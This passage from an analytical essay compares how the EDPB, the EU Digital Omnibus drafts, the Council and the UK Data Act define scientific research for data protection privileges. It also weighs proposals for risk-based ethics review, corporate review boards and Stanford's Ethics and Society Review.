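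Most of the studies companies run on their users fall between the retailer and the drug trial. The last three columns of this table apply the factors to three of these studies, assuming the GDPR had covered them all. These applications are illustrations, not rulings by the board.

| What the EDPB looks for | Checkout A/B test | Facebook's feed experiment | OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|
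| A systematic method, usually with a hypothesis or stated objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ethical standards of the field, including respect for consent, and oversight | Doubtful, since usually nobody reviews it | Doubtful, since users had agreed only to Facebook's terms and Cornell's board did not review the experiment | Partly, since Harvard's board approved it but nobody asked the users |
| Verifiable results that others can criticise, shared now or later | No | Mostly, since a journal published it | Partly, since outsiders can't check how the model classified messages |
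| Qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and publish | No | Unclear, since Facebook ran the experiment | Unclear, since OpenAI controls the data |
| The aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even alongside profit | No | Yes, alongside a product test | Yes, alongside OpenAI's own interests |
| The potential to add to science or apply knowledge in new ways | Very little | Yes | Yes |

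The checkout test is a proper randomised experiment, but it fails for the same reasons as the retailer's analysis. Facebook would not get the presumption either. It would have to argue its case, and the lack of consent and review would count against it. OpenAI's study comes closer but is weakest on independence. Anthropic's later pilot was more independent because outside teams wrote the questions.

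Unethical research is still research in the ordinary sense, but a legal definition can reasonably require good ethics when it grants privileges, because an organisation that ignores ethical standards then risks losing those privileges. The same requirement would be absurd in the American system, where the definition determines which work needs ethics review, because researchers could escape review by behaving so badly that their work no longer counted as research. A definition that grants privileges should be fairly narrow and one that imposes duties should be fairly broad, so the same wording is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

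The factors also help with the diabetes score, which the Common Rule's definition fits badly. If the shop worked with epidemiologists who published a paper on which purchases go with diabetes, that study might well qualify as research. Scoring an individual customer would not, because the score adds nothing to general knowledge. But the shop might keep years of old records under the research rules, use them to build a more accurate model, and later score new customers under the ordinary rules. Customers who had never heard of the study would then lose privacy because of it.

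### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways. It must also aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

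These conditions match three of the EDPB's six factors, but the Commission's definition leaves out a systematic method, openness and independence. A company could claim the research freedoms for a study that its own employees designed and nobody else saw. Project Mercury, which Meta stopped and did not publish, would have had a reasonable claim under that definition, since it tested whether giving up Facebook makes people feel better. Under the EDPB's factors, keeping the results secret would have counted against Meta, so those factors give companies a reason to publish that the Commission's wording does not.

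Two members of the European Parliament, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, are steering the bill through Parliament. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the Commission's definition, but Wyber reports that they have since proposed opposing versions. Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right group, follows the OECD's definition of research and development. Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, drops the sentence about commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

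The OECD's definition comes from its Frascati Manual, which statisticians use to measure how much countries spend on research and development. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A routine checkout test would probably fail because it isn't novel. But a new technique for inferring illness from groceries might pass even if the shop kept it secret, because statisticians want to count companies' confidential projects too. Counting them makes sense for measuring spending, but it is a weaker reason to let a company refuse a customer's deletion request.

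Other members have proposed amendments on whether building AI counts as research. Some would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can be scientific research if the general conditions are met, while others would exclude it. Blanket exclusion and blanket inclusion would be equally hard to defend. Exclusion could deny the research freedoms to a university team that trains a model to detect cancer, while inclusion could extend them to almost every large company that now trains models on its customers' data.

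Some members would delete the definition because they fear it would weaken data protection. Wyber, who writes from the point of view of the researchers, universities and libraries that Knowledge Rights 21 represents, replies that regulators and courts would then have to decide case by case what counts as research, as they do now. This is true, but a definition as loose as the Commission's would leave them much of the same work, because they would still have to decide what contributes to society's "general knowledge and wellbeing". Wyber also points out that other laws could borrow the definition, including copyright law and a planned act on the European Research Area. A compromise designed for privacy could then determine who may copy articles and images for analysis.

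### The governments' position

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed course during 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise that appeared to have removed the Commission's definition. By April several governments had asked for a common definition, and the Council's presidency proposed a new one. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council's explanatory note for that proposal, credits guidelines that the EDPB had adopted two days before. The new definition restored the requirements of autonomy, a systematic method, transparency and verifiable results, which the Commission had left out.

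Under the June 22 draft of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), private companies can do scientific research, and its results can serve commercial purposes, but the researchers should be independent and free from undue pressure. Transparency could involve publishing the results, with allowance for trade secrets. An organisation that claims to be doing research would have to assess and justify the claim case by case.

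The GDPR lets companies use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The Commission had also wanted to state that scientific research pursues such an interest, but the June draft says only that it may. The EDPB's guidelines accept that a company can often give research significant weight in this balancing. The company still has to weigh the interests under either version, so classifying its work as research helps its case but doesn't decide the outcome.

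Eleven national business federations opposed the governments' compromise in SPCR's *Joint Business Statement* (2026) and reminded the governments that EU leaders had asked for simpler rules to make Europe more competitive. The Council still agreed on its negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

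The October position also affects how useful the research label is. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments refused to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. If they had accepted the Commission's change, companies could have treated more of their records as outside the law and would have had less need for an exemption. But Rudl writes that the Council would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. An AI developer that can rely on this would not have to call its training runs research, though it would still miss the label's other benefits, such as the special exception to the right to deletion.

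Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on November 27, welcomes the progress in the Council's position but asks for more changes. The association of research organisations wants the law to define research by the nature and methods of the activity, not by what it might contribute to innovation. It also wants the definition to recognise basic and exploratory research, as well as reproducibility research, which is easy to overlook. Leuner's repetition of the sexual orientation study, for example, provided some of the best evidence on what the original classifier had learned, but a strict reader might deny that it was new because it applied an existing method to a known question.

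Rudl reports that Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027. It cannot start negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission until then, so the existing GDPR, which does not define research, remains in force for now.

### The British definition

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, scientific research means "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded and whether or not it is commercial. Public health studies must also be in the public interest. The House of Lords had voted to extend that requirement to all scientific research, but the government had it removed in the House of Commons.

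| Does the text mention ... | EDPB draft guidelines, April 2026 | Commission's definition, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 | UK Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A systematic method? | Yes | No | Yes | Only through the word "scientific" |
| Ethical standards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sharing or publishing results? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent researchers? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
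| A benefit to society? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for public health |

The British definition is the easiest for a company to satisfy. The shop could argue that its checkout test is scientific because it assigns customers at random and measures the difference. A regulator could answer that few people would reasonably call a comparison of two web pages science. The Act leaves the regulator and the courts to decide.

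There are reasons to leave benefit to society out of a legal definition of research. Researchers often cannot say in advance what a basic study will be good for, and a company can invent a benefit for almost anything, so requiring one is a poor way to tell research from marketing. Publication and independence are better criteria because outsiders can see whether a company has published its results and who chose the questions. The British definition requires neither.

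### Whether companies' research should count

Companies hold data that nobody else has. Only Facebook could randomly alter its users' feeds, and only OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations. If the law denied such companies the research freedoms, they would still analyse the data under the ordinary rules to improve their products, but they would have less reason to work with academics or publish. The bioethicists who defended Facebook in 2014 feared that the backlash would have a similar effect. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the law to define research "by its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge", whoever carries it out.

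Voss has a point about methods. If a university team and a company team analyse the same donated conversations in the same way, the people who wrote them face much the same risk of a leak. But the employer still matters, because a company could then change what a chatbot says to those people or which adverts they see, which a university team usually could not do. The company may also lose money if the findings are embarrassing.

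The case against giving companies these research freedoms starts with their customers, who lose some control over information about themselves when a shop keeps records longer or refuses to delete them. Customers might reasonably accept this in return for knowledge that everyone can use, as patients do when hospitals study old records, but they get much less if the shop keeps the findings secret. They also cannot challenge a false claim to be doing research if they do not know about the study. The company first decides for itself whether its work counts as research, and a regulator may never review that decision.

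This is a good argument against giving the freedoms to secret research, but it doesn't justify excluding companies that publish. The EDPB's approach is better than a broad inclusion or Kaljurand's narrower rule because it depends on how a company behaves. However, a company can satisfy the openness factor by promising to share results later, and that promise is easily forgotten. A stricter rule would require the company to register its question before it sees the data and commit to publishing whatever it finds. Such a commitment would have mattered for Project Mercury if, as the court filing alleges, Meta dropped it because of the results.

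### Proposals to review risk instead of research

Some American scholars think the law should not require review based on whether an analysis is research. The law professor Carl Coleman argued in *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (2019) that risk should decide which activities need review in advance. Under this approach, the shop could run its checkout test without review, unless page B hid the delivery fee. Facebook would have needed a review before it filtered friends' posts by emotion, whether or not it planned to publish a paper. The diabetes score would be a strong candidate for review, although it looks the least like research of the three.

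The proposal should also appeal to people who think the present rules are too burdensome. The hospitals that measured their safety checklist got into trouble because measuring it turned the work into research. A reviewer who looked only at risk would have seen doctors following accepted precautions and let them continue. Such a reviewer would also allow many surveys and interviews that now go to ethics boards mainly because a university runs them.

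Someone has to estimate the risk before the work starts. This is easy for a new drug or an electric shock but hard for a data analysis, because the risk often depends on what the analysis reveals. The researchers who had an AI agent investigate volunteers could not have known that two sets of dates would expose an affair. A company that judges its own projects also has an obvious reason to rate them as safe.

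In Europe, the GDPR requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, whether or not the work is research. The law's examples include extensive automated profiling that leads to important decisions about people, so a lender that scores applicants by their browsing would need an assessment. But the lender writes the assessment itself, usually does not have to publish it, and has to consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. Coleman's idea would therefore be more useful if someone outside the company at least checked how it had classified its projects.

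Effy Vayena and colleagues proposed a different change in *Elements of a New Ethical Framework for Big Data Research* (2016): oversight should cover all research on human subjects, whoever funds it, and continue through every stage of the data's life cycle. Safeguards would depend on the planned use and the harms it could cause. Private funding would no longer exempt a study like Facebook's experiment. The change might also have helped in Zurich, where the ethics committee reviewed a plan that apparently did not include profiling. Continuing oversight would have treated the profiles as a new stage with its own risks.

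Vayena and colleagues keep the word "research", however, so someone would still have to decide what it covers. Their framework would still exclude a bank that scores an applicant or a landlord who orders a dossier on a tenant. It suits studies that make claims about populations, while Coleman's is better for predictions about individuals.

### Who should do the reviewing

A broader trigger for ethics review would cover many more projects, and a university board that meets once a month could not handle thousands of A/B tests. In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo suggested that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", small internal committees to examine studies of their customers. Omer Tene and Jules Polonetsky discussed ethical review of company data projects in *Beyond IRBs* (2016). The panel Facebook created after the contagion experiment was an early attempt at something similar.

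An internal committee knows the product, so it can approve a new button colour in minutes and spend its time on the few experiments that might hurt someone. But, like Facebook's panel, it answers to the company whose plans it judges. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel is among those who doubt that self-regulation is enough. Their doubt seems justified when the main risk falls on people who are not customers, such as the contacts in someone's phone, because the company has little commercial reason to keep them happy.

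Companies can also hire an independent ethics board, as American drug companies often do for clinical trials. The reviewers do not work for the company, but they depend on fees, and a company that finds one board too strict can try another. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning each project to a board or by requiring companies to disclose earlier rejections, but either rule would need a new law.

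### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tested a kind of outside review that needs no new law, because researchers must complete it before they receive grant money. *Ethics and society review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, describes the process. Applicants to a participating grant programme write a statement about the risks their project could create for society, for particular groups and for the wider world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. Faculty members from several disciplines read the statement and may ask for changes.

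This review covers the harms that the Common Rule tells ethics boards not to consider. If Wang and Kosinski had applied for such a grant, the panel could have asked what a hostile government might do with a method for guessing who is gay. In the first year, the panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to include the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

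Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed researchers who went through the process that year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme. All of them were willing to submit future projects, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%, which corresponds to a sample of only about 26 people. Researchers who may want another grant also have a reason to answer favourably.

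The survey is weak evidence that the review made research safer, since nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had not been reviewed. It is better evidence that researchers found the burden acceptable, since nobody refused to go through the process again. The review may have been easier to accept because it involved asking researchers to improve their plans and did not start from a list of forbidden topics.

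It still gives a panel power over which questions scientists can practically study, which is the danger the Common Rule's restriction avoids. A panel could hold up research it disliked by asking for one revision after another. A university could limit this danger by requiring the panel to give written reasons and letting researchers appeal.

The bigger limitation is that grant conditions affect only people who need grants. Journals could ask for a similar statement before publishing a company's study, and AI companies could require one from outside teams that want their users' data. But a shop that pays for its own diabetes model and never publishes it doesn't need a grant or a journal. To reach that shop, lawmakers would have to regulate the score itself, as Germany once did when it banned credit scores based solely on a person's address.
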